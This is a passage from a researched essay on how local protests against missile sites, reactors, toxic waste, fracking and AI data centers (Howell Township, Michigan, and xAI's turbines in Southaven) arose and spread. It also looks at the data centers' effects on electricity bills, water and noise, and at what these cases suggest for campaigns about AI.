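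The Senate voted on three amendments on August 6. Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine first proposed to cut off all money for Safeguard, including research, and lost by 89 to 11. A second amendment would have barred spending on Safeguard itself but allowed research on other anti-missile systems and on Safeguard's components. The Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew then voted against it. Baucom points out that a tied amendment fails under Senate rules anyway, though histories often describe Agnew's vote as decisive. The third amendment would have stopped deployment but still paid for research on Safeguard. Smith voted against it, and it lost by 51 to 49. The House later approved Safeguard by about three to one.

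By August the suburbs no longer had missile bases to fear, so local protest can't directly explain why 50 senators voted no. But it helps explain why the ABM system was contested enough for a close vote, after Congress had spent years pressing reluctant administrations to build one. Time's *The ABM* observed in 1969 that people had discussed the weapon for years without much passion, and named the choice of suburban sites as one cause of the new intensity. The residents helped make an obscure weapons program a national issue, and scientists and senators kept the issue alive after the Army left the suburbs.

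The protests' link to the 1972 ABM Treaty is weaker. According to Brookings, the treaty limited Safeguard to two sites. Nixon's supporters had argued that the Soviet Union would bargain only over a system it expected the United States to build, and Baucom thinks that opposition in Congress kept undermining the American position during the talks. By that account, the protesters nearly prevented the treaty. But opposition also helped keep the system small. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, congressional and popular resistance made the administration give up the idea of using its treaty allowance for a base near Washington.

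Safeguard's technical weakness probably mattered more than either. Spinardi found that Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, had warned the White House in April 1970 that the system would have very little military value. Its builders' doubts probably made it easier to trade away. The United States finished one base, in North Dakota, and Congress voted to close it almost as soon as the Army declared it operational in September 1975. The program had cost over $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

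The outcome slowed one part of the arms race, since neither superpower built a national missile defense. But both kept adding warheads to their offensive missiles throughout the 1970s.

### Reactors and the limits of protest

Opposition to nuclear power began as a series of local fights over where reactors would be built. It was more loosely connected to human survival, through the technology that reactors share with bombs. Its model was Wyhl, a village in southwestern Germany where winegrowers and farmers feared that steam from a planned reactor's cooling towers would harm their crops. They occupied the site in February 1975. Police removed them, but within days more than 20,000 people came to a demonstration. Some of them retook the site and held it for months, and the reactor was never built.

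Activists in New England formed the Clamshell Alliance in 1976 and tried the same tactic at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast. On April 30, 1977, more than 2,000 people occupied the construction site. Police arrested 1,414 of them, and the state held many in National Guard armories for up to two weeks, according to HISTORY.com's *Over 2,000 protesters occupy the Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant construction site*. Similar alliances formed around the country.

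The organization split soon afterwards. In 1978 its coordinating committee agreed to replace a planned occupation with a legal rally. About 18,000 people came, making it the largest antinuclear rally in the country up to then, and everyone left after two days as agreed. According to the Clamshell Alliance's own history, many local groups felt betrayed by the decision and the organization never recovered. Members then disagreed over whether protesters should cut through the fence. When a Clamshell congress did not approve fence-cutting, its supporters founded the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which used bolt cutters and grappling hooks on the fences in 1979 and 1980, according to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*. Police responded with force instead of mass arrests.

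The wider movement drew its largest crowds after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Organizers brought at least 65,000 people to Washington that May and around 200,000 to a rally in New York in September. The movement's best-known group already existed when the accident happened, as da Rui and Fournes would advise, but it could not take much advantage of it.

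The Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017) credits the Seabrook standoff with a significant role in curbing federal plans for hundreds of reactors. That is hard to accept in full, because orders had already fallen before the mass arrests there in 1977. American utilities ordered around 40 reactors in 1973, only a handful a year from 1975, and none for about three decades after 1978. Growth in electricity demand, which had been roughly 7% a year, slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock and left utilities with more capacity on order than they could sell. Construction costs and interest rates were also rising. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, cancelled eight reactors in the early 1980s without facing protests on the scale of Seabrook.

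Protest did add to costs. Opponents fought licenses in hearings and in court, and every delay meant more interest on money the utility had already borrowed. Seabrook's owners abandoned one of its two reactors, and the other did not begin commercial operation until 1990, two years after the main owner went bankrupt. Delay hurts most when demand for electricity is weak, so protest probably helped to kill some projects that were already in trouble. In France, tens of thousands of people marched against a reactor at Creys-Malville in 1977, but the state-owned utility, which had government backing and was harder to bankrupt, still opened dozens of reactors during the 1980s.

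### From reactors to the Freeze

The Nuclear Freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, presented it at a meeting of Mobilization for Survival in December 1979. This coalition already linked nuclear weapons to nuclear power and had proposed a three-year moratorium on both, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. Forsberg told the activists that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop, instead of the United States alone. She had also considered demanding an end to military intervention abroad, but dropped the idea. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, covered only nuclear weapons.

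A coalition with both a local and a global demand rallied behind a proposal that kept only the global one. This is nearly the opposite of what Anton Leicht fears for AI.

Organizations and methods moved from the campaign against nuclear reactors to the campaign against nuclear weapons. The International Disarmament Institute, drawing on work by the peace movement scholar Robert Kleidman, reports that after the Three Mile Island accident and a leak at the Indian Point plant near New York City, environmentalists and peace activists saw they could work together. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had spent much of the 1970s on reactor safety, backed the Freeze because other concerns were "too small compared with nuclear war," in a phrase Maar quotes. Arnie Alpert, a former member of the Clamshell Alliance, told the Sun Journal that the alliance's tactics and training spread to the peace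 and gay rights movements.

There is less evidence that ordinary opponents of reactors also went on to campaign against nuclear weapons. Science for the People's *Prospects and Problems*, an activist essay from 1980, complained that the movement against nuclear power was losing vitality as people turned to the draft and the danger of war. Some of the same people may have changed causes, or public attention may have shifted. Most of the Freeze's leaders had other backgrounds. Randy Kehler, its first national coordinator, was a long-time peace activist who had gone to prison for resisting the draft during the Vietnam War. None of these accounts estimates how many people who first objected to a reactor near their home later campaigned against nuclear weapons.

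Kehler and other activists spent much of 1980 collecting over 12,000 signatures to put a nuclear freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. The measure won by 59% to 41%, according to Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, and carried 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings endorsed a freeze. On June 12, nearly a million people rallied in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the country's voters. It passed in nine of the states and lost in only three of the other places. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* gives these figures and also reports average support of 72% in five polls from 1983.

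The Freeze worked through local settings such as town meetings, as siting fights do, but a town meeting in Vermont had no power to block a missile in North Dakota. Most of the Freeze's supporters did not live near a missile base or reactor. Its size is therefore strong evidence that fear of annihilation can mobilize very large numbers of people without a local harm. Conditions were unusual, though, because officials in the Reagan administration had talked openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war. The June rally's slogan, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs," also included a material demand.

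### What the Freeze won

The campaign never got Reagan to negotiate a freeze with the Soviet Union. The House of Representatives passed a resolution for one in 1983, but the Republican-majority Senate defeated a similar measure. The Democrats put the idea in their 1984 platform and lost the election. Maar argues that the movement's popularity partly worked against it, because politicians won elections by praising the Freeze and then weakened the resolutions.

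The White House took the Freeze very seriously. Its officials formed a group to campaign against it, and Maar found a memo in which an aide argued that the administration would have to adopt the word "freeze" to co-opt much of the movement. In March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program for a shield against nuclear missiles. Unlike the earlier missile defense program, it had no sites for anybody to oppose. Maar thinks the announcement let Reagan take over the Freeze campaign's momentum.

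Historians disagree about what the Freeze achieved indirectly. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. Wittner treats this as a response to political pressure. He also credits the Freeze and its allies with the arms agreements of the late 1980s, partly because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met Western peace activists and took up some of their ideas. Maar agrees that the movement was effective. *Freeze!*, the Arms Control Association's review of his later book, endorses the argument, though the reviewer had already made the same case elsewhere. Other historians think Reagan had always hated nuclear weapons and did not need the pressure. In its description of another book on the movement, the publisher Macmillan concludes that the movement failed to stop the testing, production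 and deployment of nuclear weapons.

The change in Reagan's language is the best-supported of these effects, because it came quickly and White House records show how worried his staff were. Wittner's larger claim, that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s, is harder to defend. By then Gorbachev had come to power and the Soviet Union had collapsed, and either event could have ended the arms race without the campaign.

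News coverage of the Freeze fell rapidly after 1983, and the mass movement faded. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older disarmament group to form the organization now called Peace Action, which was still the country's largest grassroots peace group more than twenty years later.

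## Toxic waste and fracking: when local fights spread and when they do not

Seabrook and Reading are famous because people fought there. Most communities that face a risky project do much less, and a history of famous protests can't show how much less.

In *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012), Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet thought other sociologists had exaggerated how often movements arise by studying mostly successful ones. So they started with 20 American communities where developers had proposed large energy projects, such as liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminals, that were risky enough to require a federal review, and then looked at what the residents did.

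### How often people fight a risky project

Most of the 20 communities did very little to oppose the projects. McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, reports that only one produced an opposition movement, and that it was short-lived and tame. Residents held 28 protests, 24 of them in that one community, and nobody was arrested or hurt. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs. With only 20 cases, though, the true share of such projects that produce an opposition movement could be as low as a fraction of 1% or as high as 25%.

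Rachel Wright and Boudet studied the same 20 communities for *To Act or Not to Act* (2012) and counted movements in ten of them. The gap between one and ten probably comes from different definitions of a movement. Residents who fill a hearing, write letters and hire a lawyer have organized, even if they never hold a protest. Sustained protest seems to be rare, but some kind of organized opposition is fairly common.

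To learn what set the ten communities apart, the researchers read local newspapers, gathered census data and interviewed people on all sides. They then used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, scoring each community between 0 and 1 on several conditions, such as its experience with similar industry, and looking for combinations that regularly go with mobilization. This method suits a small sample in which towns may object for different reasons, but some combinations inevitably rest on only a few towns.

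*What Makes People Mobilize*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that communities were more likely to mobilize against a project if they had no industry of that type or had opposed a similar project before. Both made the project look more threatening. These communities also had political openings and resources, but those alone could not explain the opposition. Boudet's dissertation, *Contentious politics in liquefied natural gas facility siting* (2010), which covered 13 proposals for LNG terminals, adds that communities with plenty of resources mobilized regardless of the threat. The size of the threat and the political opening mattered more in communities with fewer resources.

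She also found that mobilization was enough to defeat a terminal, but that terminals often failed without it. Companies had proposed more than 50 since 2000, and only five were operating when she wrote. The proposed terminals were for importing gas, and many were no longer needed once American drillers began producing it cheaply. Campaigners who credit protest for every cancelled project will therefore overestimate their strength.

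### Love Canal and everyone's backyard

The movement against toxic waste began with a harm that had already happened. Hooker Chemical had buried roughly 20,000 tons of waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York, and in 1953 sold the land to the local school board for a dollar. The board built a school there, and houses went up around it. In 1978, newspaper reports about leaking chemicals alarmed Lois Gibbs, whose son had developed epilepsy after starting at the school. She went door to door with a petition to close the school, and residents soon formed the Love Canal Homeowners Association.

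That August, the state began moving out only the families closest to the canal, about 240 in all. The residents had no rezoning vote to win, so they had to pressure officials in other ways. In May 1980 they held two federal environmental officials in the association's office for several hours. Two days later President Carter declared an emergency that let the remaining families leave at public expense. More than 800 families eventually moved, according to the Goldman Environmental Prize's *Lois Gibbs*, which also credits Gibbs's efforts with leading to Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic sites.

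Other communities took an interest once the residents began to win. EBSCO's *Citizens' Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste Is Founded* describes hundreds of calls from people around the country asking how the association had organized, and the Goldman Environmental Prize reports more than 3,000 letters. Gibbs founded the clearinghouse in 1981 to answer them. It trained and advised local leaders and published a newsletter, *Everyone's Backyard*, according to Tufts University's *Center for Health, Environment and Justice, 1981-present*, an archive guide that uses the organization's later name.

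The organization, now known as CHEJ, says it has helped more than 15,000 groups with roughly 2.25 million members. The membership figure is exactly 150 times the number of groups, so CHEJ probably multiplied by an assumed average group size instead of counting members. Even a much smaller total would make this one of the largest networks to grow out of a neighborhood dispute.

Officials and companies often accused local opponents of NIMBYism ("not in my backyard"), or wanting somebody else to live with the waste. Activists replied "not in anyone's backyard." Their strategy, which Gibbs's organization called "plugging the toilet," was for enough communities to refuse new landfills and incinerators that disposal would become too expensive and manufacturers would produce less waste. Each local refusal would then help people in other towns.

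The strategy partly worked. Companies managed to open very few new hazardous waste landfills in the 1980s, disposal costs rose steeply, and in 1984 Congress restricted the dumping of untreated hazardous waste on land. But some of the burden fell on communities with less power to refuse. In 1978, North Carolina chose a mostly Black area of Warren County for a landfill for contaminated soil. When trucks began delivering the soil in 1982, police arrested more than 500 protesters, and the landfill opened anyway. But the protests connected toxic waste with civil rights, an early and influential case of frame bridging.

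The sociologist Andrew Szasz, in *Ecopopulism* (1994), argues that fighting for their own neighborhoods led people to broader aims. Television made toxic waste a national fear, thousands of local groups formed, and in less than a decade lasting organizations grew out of them and took up other issues. One of his chapter titles describes the path from NIMBYism to "Radical Environmental Populism." If he is right, Understanding AI is too pessimistic in doubting that people who defeat a data center will stay engaged with larger questions.

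Szasz's evidence is good on organizations and leaders, who leave newsletters, speeches and records behind. It is weaker on ordinary members, because someone who won and went home leaves little trace. He also chose a movement that had grown, a practice McAdam and Boudet criticize. His book shows that enough people moved from a local complaint to a broad program to run a national movement, but most people may still have stopped at the local complaint. That move was probably easier because the broader aims stayed close to the original complaint. A parent who worries about a leaking dump can move on to incinerators and pesticides without changing their idea of what the danger is.

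### From Dimock to the New York ban

Drillers began using new fracking methods in the early 2000s to reach gas trapped in shale. They drill down and then sideways through the rock and crack it by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. The largest American shale formation, the Marcellus, lies under parts of Pennsylvania, New York, Ohio and West Virginia.

On New Year's Day 2009, a water well exploded in Dimock, a small township in Pennsylvania where Cabot Oil & Gas had been drilling. State regulators concluded that Cabot's wells had let methane into residents' water, and in 2010 they barred the company from drilling new wells in part of the township. The filmmaker Josh Fox, whose family had received an offer to lease its land for drilling, visited Dimock and then gas fields across the country for his documentary *Gasland* (2010). In its most famous scenes, people set fire to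 the water coming out of their taps. Colorado regulators had already concluded that the gas in one of those taps came from a natural source, but the scenes still gave people in towns without gas wells a concrete image of what drilling might do to their water.

Vasi, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *No Fracking Way!*, tested whether the film led people to act. They followed all 3,322 cities in the four Marcellus states for 1,038 days, from July 2010 to May 2013. The dates and places of local screenings came from Fox, the anti-fracking events from an activist website's calendar, and most of the dates of local bans from an environmental group. They estimated how a screening within five miles changed a city's chance of an event or a ban on any given day afterwards, controlling for population, income, unemployment, politics and distance from gas wells.

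The researchers estimate that a screening raised the daily chance of an anti-fracking event by about 45% over the next two months, and by about 19% over four months. After that the effect faded. On the day of the screening, the chance was about 14 times as high, but the researchers counted any gathering as an event, even a debate in a library, so they may sometimes have counted the screening itself. Activists also chose where to show the film and probably favored towns where people were already angry. When the researchers compared similar cities with and without screenings, they still found an effect within two months, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

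More organizing was in turn associated with a higher chance of a ban. Vasi and colleagues conclude that the film contributed to bans by helping people organize and had no clear effect of its own. The evidence for this conclusion is thin, because adding organized events to their model reduced the film's estimated effect on bans by only about a fifth, though that was enough to make the effect no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

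Some other results are more useful to organizers. Known water contamination nearby did not significantly affect how much people mobilized, and living close to gas wells slightly reduced mobilization. Vasi and colleagues point out that people near wells often earn money from them or have signed nondisclosure agreements. Cities with more nonprofits overall mobilized more, but the number of environmental nonprofits made no difference. Towns were more likely to pass a ban if nearby towns already had, and less likely if unemployment was high.

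New York stopped issuing permits for large-scale shale fracking in 2008 while it studied the environmental effects, and opponents used the delay. State law prevented towns from regulating the gas industry, but two lawyers, Helen and David Slottje, argued that towns could still use zoning to keep it out. They took this argument from town to town for free. More than a hundred towns had adopted bans or moratoriums before the state's highest court agreed in June 2014. That September, a law professor who supported a statewide ban won about a third of the vote against Governor Andrew Cuomo in the Democratic primary. Cuomo's administration announced a ban in December, citing health risks. By then gas prices were low and local bans covered much of the shale, so Cuomo was giving up less than he would have a few years earlier.

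Results in other states were less encouraging. Vermont banned fracking in 2012 but had no gas industry. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned it in November 2014, and six months later the state passed a law that overrode the ban.

Local fracking bans succeeded for people who wanted to protect a particular water supply, but they did little to slow the industry. By 2015, more than 240 local governments in the Marcellus region had adopted bans, according to Vasi and colleagues. Yet gas production from the Marcellus rose nearly 13-fold between January 2007 and March 2015, and national gas production grew from about 21 trillion cubic feet in 2010 to about 38 trillion in 2023. New Yorkers kept drillers out of their state but continued to burn gas from Pennsylvania.

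### How separate fights join up

Local fights rarely spread. *From Not in My Backyard to Not in Anyone's Backyard* (McAdam and Boudet 2012) cites a count of protest events in Chicago between 1970 and 2000. Only 6% concerned national issues, and nearly three-quarters concerned the city or a neighborhood. A count from one city leaves out marches on Washington, but that omission can't fully explain such a large imbalance.

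LNG terminals offer a cleaner comparison because groups in several parts of the country faced the same kind of project in the same years. Boudet (2011) reports in *From NIMBY to NIABY* that opposition became regional on the Gulf and West Coasts but not in the Northeast. Besides frame bridging, she examines three mechanisms. Relational diffusion is the spread of ideas and tactics between people who already know each other. Brokerage occurs when someone connects groups that had no previous contact, and certification occurs when a recognized authority endorses their claims.

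Local groups usually start by sharing information, and news of a victory spreads especially well. The callers to Love Canal wanted instructions from people who had got results. McAdam argues that most would-be movements die quickly unless their first actions seem to succeed. Fracking bans also spread between neighboring towns in a way that fits this pattern, although neighbors may simply have had similar reasons to worry.

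Someone then has to connect people who have never met, as Gibbs, Fox and the Slottjes did by bringing them a method, a film or a legal argument. This is much easier in a town that already has groups able to take up the cause. McAdam's main example is the Montgomery bus boycott, which succeeded so quickly partly because respected ministers redefined their churches' purpose. The fracking results also suggest this, since the factor that mattered was the general supply of local organizations. An AI campaigner looking for allies in a new town might do better with its churches and parents' associations than with people who already follow AI.

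A common opponent helps separate groups see their disputes as one. Residents of Pennsylvania and Ohio might face different drilling companies, but all of those companies benefited from the industry's exemption from the federal Safe Drinking Water Act, which *Gasland* publicized. Data center groups have similarly found each other, often because they face the same few technology companies.

The demand also has to work in every place. Two towns can't unite behind a demand to move a facility if each is the other's alternative site, which was a weakness in the demand of residents who wanted the Army's missiles elsewhere. Any town, by contrast, can copy a ban on fracking. Yet a demand can spread across a region and still be narrow. On the Gulf Coast, fishing and environmental groups objected to terminals that would warm liquefied gas with seawater, because this kills fish eggs and larvae. A developer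 could satisfy many of these groups and still build the terminal by installing a different heating system.

Wider movements sometimes take up local disputes. When a utility in Whitehorse, in Canada's Yukon territory, planned to replace aging diesel generators with natural gas ones, residents held meetings and demonstrations and signed huge petitions. Neville and Weinthal (2016) argue in *Scaling up site disputes* that activists used the dispute to advance a broader environmental campaign by linking the generators to gas extraction far away. The utility built the gas generators anyway. Pause activists who join data center protests are attempting something similar, but their link is harder to make. An opponent of fracking has an obvious reason to oppose generators that burn gas, while a resident who objects to a data center's noise has no such obvious reason to care which models a company trains.

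How much local victories constrain an industry also depends on whether it has alternatives elsewhere. Manufacturers had few cheap ways to get rid of hazardous waste once communities blocked landfills, but gas companies shut out of New York could drill in Pennsylvania. AI companies resemble the gas companies as long as some towns still want their data centers, and almost a third of the communities that McAdam and Boudet studied welcomed the project proposed there.

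## A town against a data center: Howell Township and Memphis

Unlike some towns, Howell Township did not want a data center. The public fight there lasted about two and a half months before the developer withdrew, and local reporters and officials recorded it in detail. Opponents of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a harder task in Memphis, Tennessee, and neighboring Southaven, Mississippi, because the gas turbines they objected to were already running.

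### From a rezoning request to a withdrawal

In 2025, Stantec Consulting Michigan and Randee LLC asked Howell Township to rezone 1,077 acres of mostly agricultural land for a $1 billion data center (Planet Detroit, 2025). The companies promised 1,000 temporary construction jobs and a great deal of tax revenue. They didn't say who would use the data center, though many residents guessed Meta.

The developers wanted a conditional rezoning, which would move the land into the township's research and technology zone but allow only a data center on it. The township's planning commission and then the county's would make recommendations, and the elected township board would decide.

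The township's planning commission considered the rezoning request on September 23, meeting at the high school because officials worried about parking at the township hall. Forrester (2025), in *'The Fight's Not Over'*, describes residents asking about contaminated water and soil, property values, noise, light, and whether homes or the data center would keep power in an outage. Their biggest complaint by far was that nobody would tell them who was behind the project. Spokesmen for the developers answered that electricity costs would not rise, that the water supply was adequate, and that they would limit noise at the property line to 55 decibels. The commission voted unanimously against the request just after 2:30 a.m., according to WXYZ's *Howell Township Planning Commission recommends to deny re-zoning land* (2025).

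The project had some supporters. A meeting packet from Howell Township (2025) includes a letter in favor from the training director of Operating Engineers 324, a union whose members run heavy construction equipment. Arens (2025), an engineer and vice chair of the county's public works board, also wrote in favor, on his own behalf.

The commissioners gave a more technical reason for their vote than most of the speakers had. Rezoning would have required changing the master plan, which guides the township's long-term land use, and none of them was comfortable with that. Michigan officials need such reasons because state law restricts exclusionary zoning, or shutting out a type of land use altogether. Earlier that month, the board of Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, had refused to rezone 575 acres for a data center, and within days the landowners and a company tied to the developer sued it for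 exclusionary zoning.

The county's planners also voted unanimously against the Howell project, on November 19. The next evening about 800 people came to a meeting of the township board, expecting it to stop the project for six months. The board passed a six-month moratorium but could waive it for any applicant, and the pending rezoning request could still go ahead. The Livingston Post's *Howell Township board passes six-month moratorium, but not what opponents wanted* (2025) reports anger at officials who had signed nondisclosure agreements about the project. At the same meeting, board member Bob Wilson named Meta as the developer. Cory Alchin, an organizer of Stop the Data Center – Livingston, warned that if the board approved the rezoning, residents would collect the 900 signatures needed to force a referendum.

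The board never voted, because the developer withdrew its request three days before the deciding meeting. It left the township supervisor a voicemail on Friday, December 5, and confirmed the withdrawal in writing that Sunday. The timing may have been tactical. After a denial the developer would have had to wait a year to reapply, according to WHMI's *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Howell Township*, and after an approval it would have faced the referendum. Lauren Prebenda, who had started a petition against the project, called the withdrawal a "tactical pause" in an update to the more than 3,700 people who had signed by then (Prebenda 2025).

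### What the residents did next

A week later, Prebenda was one of about 200 people at the state Capitol protesting other data center proposals across Michigan, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Anti-data center Capitol protest comes amid opposition to Lansing project*. That December, a committee of residents began researching a permanent data center ordinance. By March 2026, Alchin had been appointed to the planning commission and Jodi Fulton, another committee member, to the township board, according to the township's minutes (Howell Township, 2026).

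Much of the work was tedious. The timeline in the Howell Township Resident Research Committee's *Data Center Ordinance Review* (2026) lists reports on definitions, building design, noise limits, battery storage and penalties for violations, along with several canceled meetings and two agendas that left the committee out. In July the committee complained that the draft had sat with the township's attorney for almost eight weeks. In *Data Centers*, the township's planning consultants, Montagno and Heath (2026), credited the committee with considerable research. Their firm also advised nearby Dexter Township, which used Howell's draft language as a sample for its own ordinance (Dexter Township, 2026). By working for both townships, the firm did some of the brokerage that Boudet describes among opponents of gas terminals.

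Howell's moratorium was still in effect in November 2026 and was due to expire on the 20th. WHMI's *Howell Twp Considers Ban on NDAs* reports that the board told its attorney that month to draft a ban on nondisclosure agreements for officials, staff and contractors. Fulton had argued for an ordinance because a board policy might not hold up in court.

Understanding AI's doubt about whether people stay active after they defeat a data center therefore seems wrong about the leaders, though it may be right about everyone else. Only 21 people signed in at the March 10, 2026, board meeting, compared with the 800 who came in November. This exaggerates the decline, since the March agenda was mostly about roads and water rates. But the residents who stayed active worked on zoning and secrecy, and none of the reports the committee lists concern what AI companies do with their computers.

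### Turbines in Southaven

xAI trains its chatbot, Grok, at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis just north of the Mississippi state line. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity on the company's schedule, so xAI set up trailer-mounted gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026 state regulators had counted 69 of them, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, as Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. That is enough electricity for more than 1.4 million homes.

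xAI had already used unpermitted turbines at the first Colossus, elsewhere in Memphis. The county health department granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, and opponents appealed. That December the county's air pollution board held a seven-hour hearing and then dismissed the appeals as moot, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*.

Southaven residents had no rezoning vote to protest before the turbines arrived. According to the law center, which represents opponents, the first public sign of unpermitted turbines there came in November 2025, when neighbors complained about noise. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, says xAI had begun installing them in August.

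Burning gas at high temperatures produces nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and can aggravate asthma. The Clean Air Act generally requires a large new source of pollution to get a permit before construction and to install the best available controls. Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that its turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than a year. In January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable turbines need permits.

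In April 2026 the NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary over what NAACP (2026) called dozens of unpermitted turbines. In its complaint, it alleged that there were at least 27 and estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. By the autumn the allegation had grown to more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The increase is plausible because the original turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts, and if emissions rose in proportion to capacity, 1,775 megawatts would produce around 6,100 tons. Both totals are estimates of what the turbines could emit, not measurements of the air over Southaven.

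In June the Justice Department sided with xAI, moving to join the case and asking the court to dismiss it, with support from Mississippi's governor (Mississippi Today 2026, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*). A Pentagon official swore that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The court refused the department's request on October 19. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the group's lawsuit (Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

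On October 30, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She ruled that the plant was not a mobile source and that the Constitution allows citizen groups to bring such suits, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The case can now go ahead, but the ruling didn't shut down any turbines.

Even if the NAACP won everything it wants, xAI could keep training Grok, and the cost might be small compared with what its data center could earn. The group wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. At the maximum, one violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million, or $3.1 billion if the court treated each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation. The energy data firm Cleanview, which Gaffney cites, estimates that AI data centers bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so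 one using all of the plant's 1,775 megawatts would earn around $20 billion a year.

### How data centers reach a household's electricity bill

Residents of Howell feared that a data center would raise their bills, and the developer said it would not. The clearest evidence on whether data centers raise bills comes from PJM, which runs the power grid in all or parts of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois.

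Electricity suppliers in PJM pay power plants for electricity and also for capacity, a commitment to be available when demand is highest. PJM sets the capacity price in an auction, and every winning plant receives the same price, including plants whose construction was paid off decades ago. A rise in expected demand can therefore make all capacity more expensive, not just the extra capacity that new customers need.

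A household that uses 2.5 kilowatts when the whole system is at its peak needs that much capacity, or 0.0025 megawatts. This example assumes that its supplier passes on the full cost.

| Year beginning in June | Auction price per megawatt per day | Household's cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.20 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $20.53 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $25.03 |

For the year beginning in June 2025, PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total to data centers, including some not yet built. The same share of this household's bill would be about $13 a month. The rest has other causes, such as the retirement of old power plants. The complaint about bills is therefore well founded for families in PJM.

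It is less certain in Howell, because most of Michigan lies outside PJM. The state's big utilities own many of their power plants, and regulators set their rates. The main risk there is that a utility builds plants and power lines for a data center that later closes or uses less electricity than planned, and then recovers the cost from its other customers. In November 2025, Michigan's regulators tried to prevent this at Consumers Energy, one of the state's two largest utilities. They required very large new customers to sign up for at least 15 years and pay for most of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not.

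A data center can lower bills if it pays its share, because the utility can spread the cost of its existing poles and wires over more sales. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle consultancy found that states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. That period mostly predates the jump in PJM's capacity price, so the pattern may not hold over the next few years. Neither the developer nor the residents could safely predict how the data center would affect bills.

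### Water

The writer Andy Masley thinks most of what people have heard about AI and water is wrong. In his 2025 essay *The AI Water Issue Is Fake*, he estimates that all American data centers accounted for about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023, when most of their work had little to do with AI. Most of that water was used to generate their electricity. The data centers themselves consumed about 50 million gallons a day, or 0.04% of the national total. He also found that Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* had overstated the relative water use of a planned data center in Chile by a factor of about a thousand because of a unit error, which Hao acknowledged.

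Berkeley Lab's higher estimate of the water used to generate the electricity would bring the total to roughly 0.5%. That is still small, and Masley's main point still holds.

His figures also help assess a claim that Michigan townships have written into law. Almira Township's *Ordinance #26-01 of 2026* (2026) justifies a moratorium partly on the ground that a very large data center can use up to five million gallons of water a day, as much as 50,000 residents use. At 100 gallons per resident, the comparison is reasonable. But a data center using that much every day would have accounted for a tenth of all the water consumed inside American data centers in 2023, so it is an extreme case and a poor guide to a typical project.

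National percentages don't show whether a particular town has enough water, however. In 2021, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the water consumed in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. A Meta data center in Newton County, Georgia, uses about 500,000 gallons a day, around a tenth of the county's total, and the county expects a shortage by 2030. A couple living nearby blamed the data center's construction for ruining their well. Meta disputes this, and Masley points out that any large building project can disturb groundwater.

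Half a million gallons a day is roughly 180 million gallons a year, which is in the range of what a large irrigated farm uses. Irrigating the whole Howell site with six inches of water in a summer would take about 175 million gallons. Most Michigan farmers rely on rain, though, so a data center could still increase the amount of water pumped locally.

A data center's water use on the hottest days can matter more than its annual total. Data centers that cool their equipment by evaporating water need the most on those days, when residents are also watering their lawns, and a town has to build its pumps and pipes to meet that demand. A sealed cooling system uses far less water but usually more electricity. Residents would learn more by asking a developer for its cooling design and highest daily water demand than by looking at any national average.

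### Noise, land and taxes

The noise complaint is stronger than the developer's answer in Howell suggested. The developer's limit was 55 decibels at the property line, about as loud as a quiet conversation. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency identified 55 decibels as the average outdoor level that protects residents, but its average adds 10 decibels to noise at night, when people are trying to sleep. A machine that hums at 55 decibels day and night therefore averages about 61 on that scale, though people in houses farther from the property line would hear less.

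Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the turbines in Southaven with her husband and children, told Gaffney that the noise already keeps the children up at night. A $7 million sound wall has done little to help. Her young son had idolized Musk before the turbines came. The family's mortgage is about $500 a month, and she doesn't believe they could afford to move.

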